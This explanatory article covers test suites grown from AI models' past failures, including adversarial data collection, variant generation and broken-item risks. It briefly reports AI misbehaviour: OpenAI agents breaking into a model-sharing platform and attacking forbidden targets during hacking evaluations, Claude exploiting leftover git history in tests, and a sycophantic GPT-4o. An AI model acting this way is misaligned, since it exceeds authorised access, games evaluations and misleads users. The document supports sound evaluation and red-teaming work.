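# Evaluation suites that grow from a model's own past failures

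## What it means for a test suite to grow from failures

A test suite for an AI system is failure-grown when its builders add new cases because they saw a model fail. The practice comes partly from software engineering, where a programmer who fixes a bug often writes a test that would have caught it, and partly from research on language models, where teams have paid people to find inputs that make a model fail. By 2026, OpenAI had built several of its published safety tests this way, and Anthropic was recommending the practice to companies that build on language models. Scores on such a suite are harder to interpret, because the cases are not a fair sample of how people use the system and the developer may have trained the model on some of them.

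### Items, graders and scores

An item is one test case, consisting of an input and a rule for grading the response. For a chatbot, the input may be a single question. An agent is a language model that acts through tools such as a customer database, so its input also includes the tools and the starting state of the database. The grader that applies the rule can be a few lines of code, a second language model with written criteria, or a person. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes an agent's own report from the outcome. A flight-booking agent may write that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

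A suite is a set of items with a common purpose, and its score is usually the share of items that the system passes. Since a model's output varies from run to run, one attempt at an item doesn't show how reliably the system passes it. An agent that succeeds on 75% of attempts will pass three times in a row only about 42% of the time (0.75³), so its score can vary widely depending on how many successes are required. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 easy prompts arranged in families of four. The best five models passed 96% to 98% of prompts on a single try, but averaged 85.8% on a stricter score that requires consistent success across a family.

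### Why fixed suites wear out

A fixed test suite is informative only while systems score differently on it. Models learn to pass the easy items first, as *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues, and an item that every model passes no longer helps distinguish them. Researchers call the end of this process saturation. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how common saturation is among benchmarks, the public suites on which developers compare models. They divided the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by its standard error to get a ratio, R. Their index, exp(−R²), approaches 1 as the gap shrinks relative to its standard error. Of 60 text benchmarks, 29 had an index of 0.7 or more.

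Akhtar and colleagues calculated the standard error using the square root of the number of items instead of the number itself, so that a few very large benchmarks would not look immune to saturation. For a benchmark of 1,000 items on which the best model scores 95% and the fifth-best 92%, their index is 0.79, which counts as high saturation. With the raw number of items, the same gap is 2.7 standard errors wide and the index falls almost to zero. When they tried the raw number themselves, the ranking of benchmarks barely changed (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of benchmarks kept the same saturation label. Their ranking is therefore more trustworthy than their figure of "nearly half" saturated. They also point out that saturation can be good news, because models may have mastered the task if the items were valid.

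One remedy is to choose questions that current models fail. In *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and a consortium of contributors (2026) noted that models had passed 90% on popular benchmarks and introduced a much harder one, Humanity's Last Exam. Its organisers tried every question on leading models and rejected any that a model could answer. When the exam was released in early 2025, GPT-4o scored 2.7% and OpenAI's o1 scored 8%, according to the University of Sydney (2026). By autumn 2026, Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models independently, listed the exam under "Legacy Evaluations" on its methodology page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*. Selecting questions this way once had kept the exam current for less than two years.

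Developers have had the same trouble with their private suites. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report that accompanied that model, described the company's standard test for disallowed content as relatively saturated, and OpenAI moved to a harder set. Thirteen months later, its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) retired two older tests of prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in material that a model reads) for the same reason. Instead of replacing a suite each time it saturates, a developer can keep adding to it.

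### The loop

A test suite grows in rounds. When a model fails, someone records the failure and confirms that the model was at fault. The team then writes test items based on the failure, the developer changes the model, and the team runs the enlarged suite again. The source model is the model whose failure the new items are based on.

In a hypothetical case, an online shop tests its support agent on a suite of 40 items, and the agent passes 36, or 90%. A customer with two recent orders then writes that her kettle arrived broken and asks for a refund. The agent opens her account, picks the newest order, and refunds a pair of headphones instead of the kettle.

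The team first has to record more than the conversation, because rerunning an agent rarely reproduces what it did. The model's output varies, and the database has changed since. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes a tool that saves each model call and tool call, so that a developer can replay the recorded steps leading up to a mistake and run only the repaired part live. In one of the paper's six test incidents, the agent also got a refund wrong, because it mistook the order number for the refund amount.

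The next step is to confirm that the item has a clear right answer. If the customer had written only "it arrived broken", the agent's guess would have been careless, but the right answer would also have been unclear, so the message would have made a bad item. Anthropic proposes that two experts, working separately, should reach the same verdict on every item. It also warns that when a strong model fails an item on every one of many attempts, the item is usually broken.

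The kettle case is clear, so the team turns it into an item. The grader checks that the database shows a refund for the kettle and none for the headphones. The team then writes, by hand or with a model's help, five variants, which are new items that test the same weakness in other circumstances. The original failure and its variants form a failure family. In one variant, the newest order is the correct one. Without that variant, the developer could get the agent to pass by teaching it never to act on the newest order. Anthropic ran into this problem with web search, where testing only cases that call for a search risks producing a model that searches for nearly everything.

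The suite now has 46 items. The unchanged agent passes the same 36 old items and one of the six new ones, so its score drops from 90% to 80%. The developer retrains it on four of the new items and keeps the other two held out, meaning nobody who trains the model or chooses between versions sees them. Version 2 passes 37 of the old items and all six new ones, for a score of 93%.

Version 2 is the source model in the second round. A customer's first kettle order was cancelled and replaced, and the agent refunds the cancelled order. The team writes six more items, and version 2 passes one of them. After another round of training, version 3 passes 49 of 52 items, or 94%.

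The shop's managers have seen scores of 90%, 93% and 94%, but each comes from a different suite. On the 40 items given to all three versions of the agent, the number passed rose from 36 to 37 and then stayed there. The agent may well have become much better at refunds, but the headline scores are a poor guide to whether it did.

### Where the failures come from

The shop's failures came from customers. A failure in real use shows that the situation can arise, and Anthropic tells teams that 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures make a good start. OpenAI tests new models on ChatGPT conversations in which users flagged a factual error. One of its checks is whether the new model repeats that error. But user complaints are sparse, lean toward severe faults, and come late. In spring 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered and agreed with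 users too much. OpenAI wrote afterward that its offline tests had generally looked good and that it had no deployment evaluation for sycophancy. The GPT-5 system card, three months later, included a sycophancy test.

Instead of waiting for failures, a developer can pay people to make the model fail. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) describes a platform where people tried to write inputs that a target model would misclassify but another person would not, and other people checked the results. In the platform's hate-speech task, trained analysts attacked a model over four rounds, and the team retrained it after each one. Of 41,255 examples, 43.9% were confirmed errors. Kiela and colleagues put the cost of an earlier dataset of the same kind at about a dollar per example, compared with roughly fifty cents for an ordinary one, and they expected the cost to rise as stronger models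 became harder to fool. They also acknowledged that people trying to fool a model may write things that no ordinary user would.

Other models can also search for failures. *Benchmark Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2026) describes an automated cycle that examines a model's wrong answers, writes new items based on those mistakes and retests the same model. *ProbeAgent* (2026) starts from an explanation of why an agent failed and builds executable tests around it, while *StressEval* (2026) synthesises a whole benchmark from a collected set of failures. An automated search can run far longer than a paid team, but it finds the failures that the searching model is good at finding. OpenAI partly addresses this limitation in its test for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. Attacker models wrote the prompts by attacking earlier GPT models, and half of the prompts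 came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce training data. That half is better evidence of whether the new model's resistance extends beyond the attacks it trained on.

### What the suite is for

The shop's team used its items in three ways, probably without thinking of them as separate.

A regression suite consists of items that a system already passes, rerun after every change to make sure that old faults stay fixed. Anthropic expects a pass rate near 100% on such items and treats any drop as a sign that something has broken. Kiela and colleagues draw a comparison with software, where it would be a bad idea to throw away old tests because you have written new ones. Some builders collect these items on purpose. *Pioneer Agent* (2026), a system that retrains small models on their production failures, pairs each set of failures with a sample of cases that the model got right,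 30% to 100% as large as the set of failures.

The team also used its items as training data. Dynabench's examples were meant from the start both to test current models and to train stronger ones. Developers can also train on a grader's scores. For GPT-5, OpenAI scored responses for sycophancy and used that score as a reward signal. It then reported that the main model scored 0.052 on a sycophancy test, compared with 0.145 for GPT-4o (lower is better). That drop alone would be weak evidence, because training against such a score should produce roughly that result. OpenAI's measurements of a random sample of live responses are much more convincing, with sycophancy falling by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users.

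Finally, the team used the items to measure whether a new model is better, and by how much. After the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents broke into a platform for sharing AI models during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI wrote a test that gives a model very hard hacking problems and places an easier, forbidden target nearby. At maximum reasoning effort, the older GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. OpenAI built no training environments to match this test, although its training did penalise cheating in other tasks, so the comparison between the two models is fairly clean. The test does not measure how often either model would misbehave in ordinary work, and OpenAI cautions that it covers two planted services in unusually difficult challenges.

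Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, write that developers' pre-release tests generally serve "two intertwined goals": stress-testing a model in rare situations, and learning which misbehaviours will occur in use and how often. A suite chosen for its difficulty is much better for stress-testing than for estimating how often misbehaviours will occur.

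I think most disputes about failure-grown suites begin when people use one suite for all of these jobs. The system nearly always passes a good regression item, so that item is almost useless for measuring progress. An item used in training can still show whether the old fault has returned, but a pass no longer shows that the model handles cases it has not seen. In the shop's suite, only the two held-out kettle items could have shown that version 2 had learned to find the right order, and the team averaged them with the other 44.

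### Three views and four disagreements

One view is that past failures are the best source of tests because they show where a system really breaks. Another is that a test measures something only if its items are a representative sample, drawn at random from the use the score is meant to describe. A third is that a growing set of items can measure well if its builders calibrate it with item response theory, as educational testers do. Item response theory is a family of statistical models that put test-takers' ability and items' difficulty on one scale.

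Supporters of these suites disagree about whether items chosen from one model's failures can rank other models, and whether retraining on those items repairs the underlying weakness or only raises the test score. They also disagree about whether an item stays equally hard from one round to the next for models of the same ability, and whether scores from different rounds are comparable once the suite has changed.

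## How one observed failure becomes many test items

The shop's five variants of the kettle refund are useful only if the team understands why the agent refunded the headphones, and a single conversation is consistent with several explanations. The agent may always pick the newest order or the most expensive one, or it may ignore product names. If the team guesses wrong, its five items will test for a weakness the agent doesn't have.

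### From a bad conversation to a named weakness

The team has to record the agent's standing instructions and tool descriptions as well as the conversation and the database, and start every rerun from a clean copy of that state. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the git history (a log of changes to code) left over from earlier attempts.

Next, the team runs the saved input many times. If the agent makes the mistake in one run out of ten, four reruns will all pass about 66% of the time (0.9⁴), and a team that stops there may dismiss a fault that affects one in ten customers in that situation. With 20 reruns, the chance of seeing no failure falls to 12%.

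A failure rate also lets the team cut the input down to whatever triggers the mistake. The team changes one part of the input, reruns it, and keeps the change if the agent fails about as often as before. Suppose the agent fails in 12 of 20 runs of the kettle conversation. It fails in 11 without the customer's greeting and her complaint about the courier, and in 13 when the prices are swapped so that the headphones cost less than the kettle. It never fails when the order dates are swapped so that the kettle is the newest purchase. The failure therefore depends on the order dates and apparently not on the prices. With so few runs, the team can detect only large effects, and a drop from 12 failures to 9 could easily be chance.

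The failure that prompts new test items can be small. In *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022) report on a commercial sentiment classifier, a program that labels text as positive, negative or neutral. It labelled "I really liked this place" positive but "I really like this place" neutral.

The team can now write the weakness down as one condition and the behaviour it calls for: when a customer has several recent orders, refund the one she describes, whatever its date. Keeping to one condition takes discipline. When Kelly and colleagues at Google DeepMind were preparing Humanity's First Exam, they sorted 500 pilot prompts into broad areas such as visual perception and arithmetic, and found that prompts often mixed several skills. They ended up with 23 narrower abilities. If a prompt requires a model to read a sign and then pick out the third letter of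 each word, a wrong answer doesn't show which step failed.

### Variants from a language model, filtered by a person

People write variants slowly and tend to repeat themselves. AdaTest, which Ribeiro and Lundberg built at Microsoft Research before ChatGPT was released, used GPT-3 to propose tests that a person accepted or rejected.

A test in AdaTest is an input with an expectation, for example that a classifier should not label "I am a racial minority" as negative. The tool puts several existing tests on one topic, seven by default, into a prompt for GPT-3. Tests that the target model fails badly tend to go near the end of the prompt, where they have more influence on the output. GPT-3 writes between 25 and 150 new tests. AdaTest runs them all on the target model and sorts them by how badly the model fails. A person reads only the top few and adds the valid ones to the topic, for use in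 the next prompt.

Repeating this moves the tests toward the model's weak spots, even when the tester starts with no failures. One tester began with "This is not good", which the sentiment classifier correctly gave zero confidence of being positive. That confidence rose to 0.28 for a sentence about pizza that wasn't "any good" and to 0.6 for one about Thai escargot. It reached 0.94 for "I didn't think the eggs were very good", a clear failure.

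In AdaTest, a person filters the tests GPT-3 proposes because many are wrong. For instance, one proposed test required a classifier not to label "I'm tired of being silenced" as negative. The sentence is negative, so the classifier was right and the test was faulty. Without the filter, AdaTest would have stored that test as a failure and prompted GPT-3 for more like it.

Ribeiro and Lundberg measured the gain in two user studies. In the first, ten people with a background in machine learning tested the sentiment classifier and an auto-complete system, with eight minutes for each task. They found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with CheckList, an earlier tool for writing tests from sentence templates. In the second, 24 people with no technical background tested a filter for toxic comments. They found about ten times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with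 an interface modelled on Dynabench, the model-fooling platform described earlier. They always used the Dynabench-style interface first, so practice may explain part of the gain. Ribeiro and Lundberg put a loose upper bound of 2.5-fold on the effect of practice, which would still leave a fourfold improvement.

Half of those 24 people were progressives and half were conservatives. They were asked to write political statements that were fit to post but that the filter flagged as toxic, some for their own side and some on behalf of the other. Additional raters judged statements written for their own side, and accepted those by outsiders only half as often as those by people on that side. Whoever decides the right answer for a test item should therefore know the people it is about, and the same presumably applies to a support team guessing what customers mean.

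AdaTest needs a score for how badly the target model failed. A classifier's confidence can serve as that score, but a support agent that refunds the wrong order produces no comparable number. Newer generators therefore rely on repeated runs or on a second model that judges the result.

### Cases where the opposite behaviour is right

The shop's team included one variant in which the newest order was the correct one, to guard against overcorrection. Ribeiro and Lundberg saw overcorrection repeatedly. For example, after they trained a sentiment model on the neutral statements about immigration that it had wrongly labelled negative, it often labelled strongly negative statements about immigration, such as "I oppose the muslim ban", as neutral.

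Another model had to recognise duplicate questions. After training on pairs such as "How do I become more patient" and "How do I become less irritable", which mean roughly the same, it also treated "more patient" and "more irritable" as duplicates. No topic in the existing test suite covered that exact mistake, and Ribeiro and Lundberg found it only when they searched for failures again after the training. A team can write the obvious opposite cases in advance, but it will find others only by testing the repaired model.

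*AdaT²* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) turns the search for opposite cases into a procedure for agents that follow a written policy. It treats each condition in the policy as a boundary between requests that the agent must handle differently. In one example, a bank's agent may change an account only after the customer gives two of four personal details. A customer who asks for a higher cash-withdrawal limit and gives her date of birth and phone number meets this condition. If she gives only her date of birth, the agent has to ask for another detail.

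AdaT² first holds exploratory conversations with the agent and collects what it says about its own rules, since agents often explain why they refuse something. A language model turns these replies into statements, each with one condition and the behaviour expected under it. The generator writes a plain test from a statement alone. For a transformed test, it also receives an instruction such as "omit one required input", which can move the test to the other side of the boundary or to a different boundary.

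In one experiment, 126 statements and 91 instructions made 11,466 possible pairs, but a run could try only 400. AdaT² picks the statement least similar to those it has already used for transformed tests. It picks the instruction with a bandit algorithm, a rule for dividing tries among options whose value is unknown. After each try, the algorithm updates its estimate of that instruction's value according to whether the pair produced a test and whether the agent passed it.

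Lin and colleagues tried the method on four simulated businesses. The transformed tests covered between 13 and 46 documented boundaries per business that the plain tests had missed, which is good evidence that opposite cases don't appear by themselves. They then planted eight policy faults in an airline agent and eight in a retail agent. AdaT²'s tests caught all eight airline faults and four of the retail faults, while those of an earlier tool, AgentEval, caught five and two. But AdaT²'s suites had more than three times as many tests, so it's hard to tell how much of the advantage comes from better tests.

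The share of faulty tests is a bigger concern. A language model with access to the policy, the tool code and the database checked every test and accepted between 74.3% and 88.3% as valid boundary tests. In the worst case, about one in four items would be unusable if a developer added the output straight to a suite. AdaT² also depends on the agent following its policy in most conversations, because the expected behaviour comes from the agent's own replies. If the shop's agent told every customer that refunds go to the newest order, the method could record this fault as the expected behaviour.

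### Near-duplicates

Ten items that differ only in whether the customer bought a kettle, a toaster or a lamp will mostly pass or fail together. The team learns little more from all ten than from one, yet the weakness they test gets ten times the weight in the total score.

One remedy comes from software testing. *Adaptive Testing for LLM-Based Applications* (2025) starts with a large pool of candidate inputs, then repeatedly selects and runs the one farthest from the tests already chosen until the suite reaches the required size. Earlier work on ordinary software suggests that small, spread-out test sets like this reveal defects efficiently.

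Text distance can be a misleading way to find duplicates. Two kettle items may have the same wording and differ only in two database dates, but require different refunds. A filter that compares wording would delete one of them, so the suite would lose the opposite case. It is safer to group items by trigger and expected behaviour first, then look for near-duplicates only within each group.

### Removing the person from the loop

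A generator that runs without a human filter needs another way to check answers. In programming, the computer can run the answer, and *BenchEvolver* (2026) uses this to turn benchmarks that models have mastered into harder ones. Each task has a written problem, a reference program that solves it, a set of hidden tests, and the software that runs them. A Proposer creates new tasks from old ones by working from the solution. An Evaluator checks that the new task's parts are consistent with one another, then gives each target model several attempts. An attempt succeeds only if the program passes every hidden test. A Memory component feeds past successes and failures back to the Proposer.

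The system keeps the tasks that models fail, whereas educational testers more often aim for a chosen difficulty. It doesn't need a generator stronger than the models under test, because running the code shows whether an attempt was right. The consistency checks come before the selection on failure, because otherwise a task with a wrong answer key would look like a very hard one. However, the checks can't catch an error in interpreting the written problem if the reference program and the hidden tests both contain it. The program will pass the tests, and every model that interpreted the problem correctly will fail them.

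### Humanity's First Exam, step by step

To build Humanity's First Exam, which Google DeepMind released on November 24, 2026, Kelly and colleagues collected widely shared posts on X and Reddit in which ordinary users showed new models making elementary mistakes. They used the posts to work out the exam's categories, then wrote new prompts, which they call seeds, because the posts might have ended up in training data.

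A seed had to target a single ability, and reviewers had to agree that the task was simple, that people could easily do it without expertise, and that a failure by a leading model would look absurd. The seed also had to cause at least one error when five models tried it four times each. Two of the five models came from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, which may slightly bias comparisons between the companies.

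The failure rule is lenient. Five models with four runs each make 20 attempts, so a prompt that every model gets right 95% of the time has a 64% chance of producing at least one error (1 − 0.95²⁰). Some seeds may have qualified because of an error that rarely recurs. The rule is reasonable for a test of consistency, but meeting it is weak evidence that a particular seed reflects a lasting weakness.

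According to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, each seed in the final exam has three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic the same. Kelly and colleagues had 321 seeds that met all their criteria, and the released exam has 136 families of four prompts. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that 79 of these families use images and 57 use only text.

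The exam's prompt score, pass@1, is the share of prompts that a model answers correctly on one try. The family score is much stricter. A model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four prompts correctly four times each, so one mistake in 16 answers means no credit.

| Model | Prompts right on one try | Families right every time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Average of the top five | 96% to 98% (range) | 85.8% |
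| Weakest of 18 models | not reported here | 18.6% |

If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors fell at random, it would get all 16 answers right in only about 70% of families (0.978¹⁶). It actually does so in 92.4%, so most of its errors must fall in a small number of families. Unlike scattered errors, a cluster points developers to a weakness they can look for.

Kelly and colleagues also report a Family Reliability Gap, the share of families a model solves at least once minus the share it solves every time. It ranges from 7.6 percentage points for Astra to 80.1 for the weakest model. Each of the 12 representative models in their chart solves between 98.5% and 100% of families at least once, so the gap is almost exactly 100 minus the family score and adds little information beyond that score.

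About 73% of the wrong answers came from visual perception errors, such as misjudging a position or miscounting objects. Extra reasoning time helped much less with these than with text. Google DeepMind estimated the uncertainty in the family score by resampling whole families instead of single prompts. This is the right choice for any suite built from variants, because four related prompts provide less information than four unrelated ones.

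Google DeepMind keeps 432 of the 544 prompts private. It is also running a contest until December 15 for everyday questions that current models still get wrong, and Rojas expects the winning entries to shape later versions.

### How broken items get in

Some items in any large pool are broken: the answer key is wrong, the question is ambiguous, or the grader rejects correct answers. A good model fails most of these, so selecting the items it fails raises the share of broken ones. For example, if 50 of 1,000 candidate items are broken and a model fails all 50 but passes some of the others, broken items make up 5% of the pool but a larger share of the failures.

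| Sound items the model passes | Sound items it fails | Broken items it fails | Broken share of all failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 190 | 50 | 21% |
| 90% | 95 | 50 | 34% |
| 98% | 19 | 50 | 72% |

The problem gets worse as models improve, even though the pool stays the same. If a reviewer catches nine of every ten broken items, five remain, and those five still make up about a fifth of the new items for the strongest model in the table.

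Humanity's Last Exam was especially exposed to wrong answer keys, because its organisers kept only questions that their models failed, and a question with a wrong key easily passes that filter. The organisers relied on experts to catch these errors. According to Texas A&M University (2026), specialists reviewed each question to make sure that it had one unambiguous, verifiable answer.

Google DeepMind used ordinary people to check that the prompts could be answered. Faisal reports that at least three of four independent raters had to answer each seed in the final exam correctly, and that the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt. The models' results also limit how many impossible prompts the exam can contain. Astra answered 97.8% correctly, so at most about 12 of the 544 prompts can be ones it never gets right.

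For a developer's own suite, Anthropic recommends writing a reference solution for every item, a known answer that passes all the graders. This proves that the item is solvable and that the graders accept at least one correct response, though they may still reject others. When Anthropic first ran Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench, a test of whether agents can reproduce published research, the model scored 42%. A researcher then found that the grader required "96.124991…" and rejected "96.12", that some instructions were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved randomness, so their results couldn't be reproduced exactly. After the repairs the score was 95%, though part of the rise came from switching to a less restrictive scaffold, the software through which the model acts.

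Missing instructions are another common fault. An audit of Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line work, found that a task could require a script without specifying where to save it, while the grader checked only one location. The evaluation group METR found tasks with instructions to reach a certain score, although the grader required the agent to exceed it. Models that followed the instruction did worse than models that ignored it. Anthropic's rule is that the task description should make clear everything the grader checks.

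Graders can also be too strict about method. Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking item because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer. Anthropic advises teams to grade the result rather than the exact sequence of steps, since agents often find valid approaches that nobody anticipated. When a language model does the grading, teams should compare its verdicts with those of human experts and allow it to answer "Unknown" when it lacks the information to decide.

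Anthropic doesn't accept a score until someone has read some of the transcripts, the full records of what the agent did. When a suite is built from past failures, reviewers should also read conversations that were graded as passes. If the shop's grader had checked only that some refund went through, it would have counted the headphones refund as a success, and the team would never have known there was a failure to write test items from.

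## The case for testing models on their past failures

Isolating triggers, writing variants and removing broken items take far more work than rerunning a fixed set of questions. Supporters think the work is worthwhile because fixed tests become less useful over time and nobody can foresee every fault. They also argue that tests should catch any known fault that returns, and that testing should focus on areas where models are weak.

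### Rare faults and worn-out tests

Random sampling is a slow way to find rare faults. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), about 0.056% of GPT-5.5's turns in ordinary ChatGPT conversations would violate the company's harassment policy without other safeguards. At that rate, a developer would have to grade about 89,000 turns to find 50 violations. OpenAI also has a set of hard conversations built around cases that its earlier models handled badly. GPT-5.5 failed 17.8% of the harassment items in that set, so a developer would have to grade only about 280 items to find 50 failures.

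Kiela and colleagues, who built the Dynabench platform, consider the average case "much less interesting" than the worst case, because a system in critical use has to cope with the worst. They also argue that a high score on a fixed test can hide weaknesses. GLUE's creators thought the methods available in 2018, when they released this collection of language tasks, could not solve it. Models saturated it within a year and soon topped the leaderboard of its successor, SuperGLUE. Yet the same generation of models failed simple examples that researchers wrote to probe them.

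The argument about foresight is the hardest to answer, because people can only write tests for faults they have thought of. After a new model misbehaved in ways that OpenAI's tests had missed, the company's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) concluded that no fixed suite "can anticipate every behavior".

Anthropic describes teams without tests as stuck in a loop of discovering a problem in production, fixing it, and creating another. Rerunning a stored failure at least shows whether the old problem has come back. OpenAI reran jailbreaks from earlier testing periods on GPT-6 Astra for this reason.

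### Build it, break it, fix it

*Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (Dinan, Humeau and colleagues, 2019) applied a method from secure programming to a classifier that flags offensive chat messages. The researchers trained BERT, a small language model by today's standards, on about 115,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Paid workers then tried to write messages that they considered offensive but that the classifier would mark as safe. After collecting 1,000 successful attacks, the researchers retrained the classifier on them together with the old data. In later rounds, a message counted only if both the original classifier and the newest one marked it as safe.

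The workers' average score fell from 4.56 points in the first round to 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third. The share of their messages that got through fell from 74% to 31% to 18%. These are the paper's most persuasive numbers, because the workers attacked each retrained version with new messages.

The attacks also used different kinds of insults from ordinary offensive messages. Dinan and colleagues compared 100 first-round attacks with 100 offensive messages from workers who weren't trying to fool a classifier. None of the attacks contained profanity, compared with 13% of the other messages, while 23% of the attacks contained negation, compared with 12% of the others. One attack used the phrase "snakes hiding in the grass", which contains no offensive word. The workers found figurative insults like this without being told to look for them, though a researcher could have thought of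 them in advance.

Dinan and colleagues also trained versions on equal numbers of ordinary offensive messages to see whether the extra data alone explained the gains. They scored every version by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged messages that are offensive) and recall (the share of offensive messages that are flagged) into a score of up to 100.

| Test set | Original | Trained on 3,000 ordinary messages | After attack round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
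| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wikipedia comments | 83.3 | 82.1 | 81.3 | 78.9 | 78.0 |
| Ordinary offensive messages | 68.1 | 88.0 | 83.0 | 85.3 | 83.7 |
| Round 1 attacks | 0 | 68.6 | 71.8 | 79.0 | 78.2 |
| Round 2 attacks | 0 | 31.8 | 0 | 64.4 | 62.1 |
| Round 3 attacks | 0 | 13.7 | 32.1 | 0 | 59.9 |

The versions that score 0 do so by design, since an attack entered the set only if they had missed it. Some comparisons between versions are therefore meaningless. On the round 3 attacks, the version from round 1 scores 32.1 and its improved successor scores 0, but the successor scores lower only because the workers had to fool it.

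The fairest comparison is between the last version and the one trained on ordinary messages, because neither was a target in these rounds. On round 3 attacks, the last version scores 59.9 and the other scores 13.7. That gap is far too large to be due to chance, even though each round's test set has only 100 offensive messages. But the last version had a considerable advantage because it had trained on other attacks from the same three rounds.

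Retraining made the classifier flag many more harmless comments. On the Wikipedia comments, recall rose from 82% to 86% between the original classifier and the last version, while precision fell from 85% to 71%. The attack rounds couldn't expose this fault because workers scored only when the classifier missed something offensive.

Dinan and colleagues then gave the workers a piece of conversation and asked for an offensive reply, which let them write insults that depended on context. Against the classifier from the third round, their average score rose again to 2.89. In one conversation, a speaker mentioned working at a gas station, and the other replied that he needed to follow his own dream so he wouldn't have to work in one. Three rounds of repair had taught the classifier little about this kind of attack. Supporters can reasonably answer that the loop worked because it found the gap,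 but the gap was not apparent from the low score in round 3.

### Adversarial NLI

Adversarial NLI (Nie et al., 2020) applied the same loop to natural language inference, a task in which a model reads a passage and a statement and decides whether the passage implies the statement, contradicts it, or does neither. An annotator received a passage and one of these three labels, and had to write a statement that fit the label but fooled the model. Other people checked the successful attempts.

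Kiela and colleagues describe how the target model grew stronger over three rounds. In the first round, it was a single BERT model trained on two standard collections of inference examples. In the second and third, it was an ensemble (a group of models whose answers are combined) built on the stronger RoBERTa. The researchers trained the ensemble on more outside data and on everything annotators had written in earlier rounds. The passages came from Wikipedia in the first two rounds and from a mixture of sources in the third.

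In the later rounds, fewer than one attempt in ten produced a confirmed error. Models that scored above 90% on the standard collections scored no higher than 50% on the items from those rounds, and GPT-3 did barely better than guessing when given only a few examples. All of these models are now many generations old, so their scores don't show how well current systems would do.

As the target model improved, people needed more attempts to find a failure, but the failures they found were also hard for other models of the period. Kiela and colleagues wanted to use the rate at which people fool a model as a measure of progress in its own right. This measure is attractive because a model can't memorise attacks that nobody has written yet. However, the rate also depends on the attackers' skill and patience. In Adversarial NLI, the model, its training data and finally the source of the passages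 all changed between rounds, so nobody can attribute a change in the rate to the model alone.

Attacks that fool stronger models may also be harder for people. Kiela and colleagues cite *Beat the AI*, a 2020 question-answering experiment in which people took longer to write each valid attack when the target model was stronger. Human accuracy on the resulting questions also fell.

### Dynabench and its critics

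Dynabench turned these separate experiments into a public platform. Visitors typed an example, saw the model's prediction within moments, and could inspect which words had influenced it. If the model was wrong, they could explain why. The platform opened with four tasks: inference, question answering, hate speech and sentiment analysis. In sentiment analysis, which many researchers regarded as solved, 35% of the 19,975 examples were confirmed model errors.

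The best evidence for the platform's approach came from the four rounds on hate speech described earlier. In about half of the entries after the first round, analysts also made a minimal change that reversed the correct label, which guards against the one-sided training that hurt Dinan's classifier. The final model scored 94% on HateCheck, beating the models in the original HateCheck study. HateCheck is a separate set of diagnostic tests that shares two authors with the Dynabench paper. Its items didn't come from the model's own failures, so this result is stronger evidence than a high score on the attack rounds would be.

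Kiela and colleagues raised the main objections to their own project, including that people trying to fool a model write unnatural text. They had found that workers produced more varied sentences when they edited a real product review than when they started from scratch, so a better interface helps somewhat. Their main answer was to test on natural data as well, to measure both average and worst-case performance. This is sensible, but in giving that answer they conceded that a suite grown from past failures can't replace a sample of ordinary use.

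Another worry was that progress might go in circles. If annotators concentrate on one new weakness, the next model may improve on it but lose the gains from earlier rounds. Kiela and colleagues proposed testing every model on all the rounds and on good fixed tests, perhaps giving recent rounds more weight. This addresses the problem as long as someone keeps paying to run the old items.

When asked how a suite built against current models could account for future ones, they answered, "Obviously, we can't". They hoped that a varied ensemble of good models would stand in for future models, and they used two models with different architectures for the fourth round of inference data. They acknowledged that they had no guarantee this would work.

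They said that comparing results from a changing benchmark was probably the main obstacle to adoption. They replied that machine translation researchers already accept that scores on the 2014 and 2016 tests aren't comparable. This is their weakest answer, because a yearly contest needs only to rank that year's entries, whereas a developer wants to know whether this year's model is better than last year's. Their plan to have researchers upload whole models was more promising, because the platform could then run old models on new items.

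Facebook later handed Dynabench to MLCommons, an industry consortium that maintains shared benchmarks. The method has since become common practice inside companies, where developers have their own models and a constant supply of failures from real users.

### Anthropic's two kinds of suite

The current argument for product teams is more modest than Dynabench's. Anthropic advises starting with 20 to 50 tasks drawn from real failures, because most changes early in development have large effects, which a small sample can detect. On 40 items, a rise from 50% to 80% is about three standard errors and very unlikely to be luck. A rise from 90% to 95% is less than one standard error, so a mature agent needs a larger or harder suite.

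Anthropic advises teams that already have users to build tests from the failures in their bug tracker and support queue, starting with those that hurt users most. It thinks this also keeps the suite close to actual use. The suite does then contain situations that users encounter, though not in proportion to how often they occur.

Anthropic separates capability tests from regression tests. A capability suite holds tasks that the agent struggles with and should start with a low pass rate, so that the team has "a hill to climb". Once the agent reliably passes a group of these tasks, they "graduate" to the regression suite, which checks whether the agent can still do them reliably rather than whether it can do them at all.

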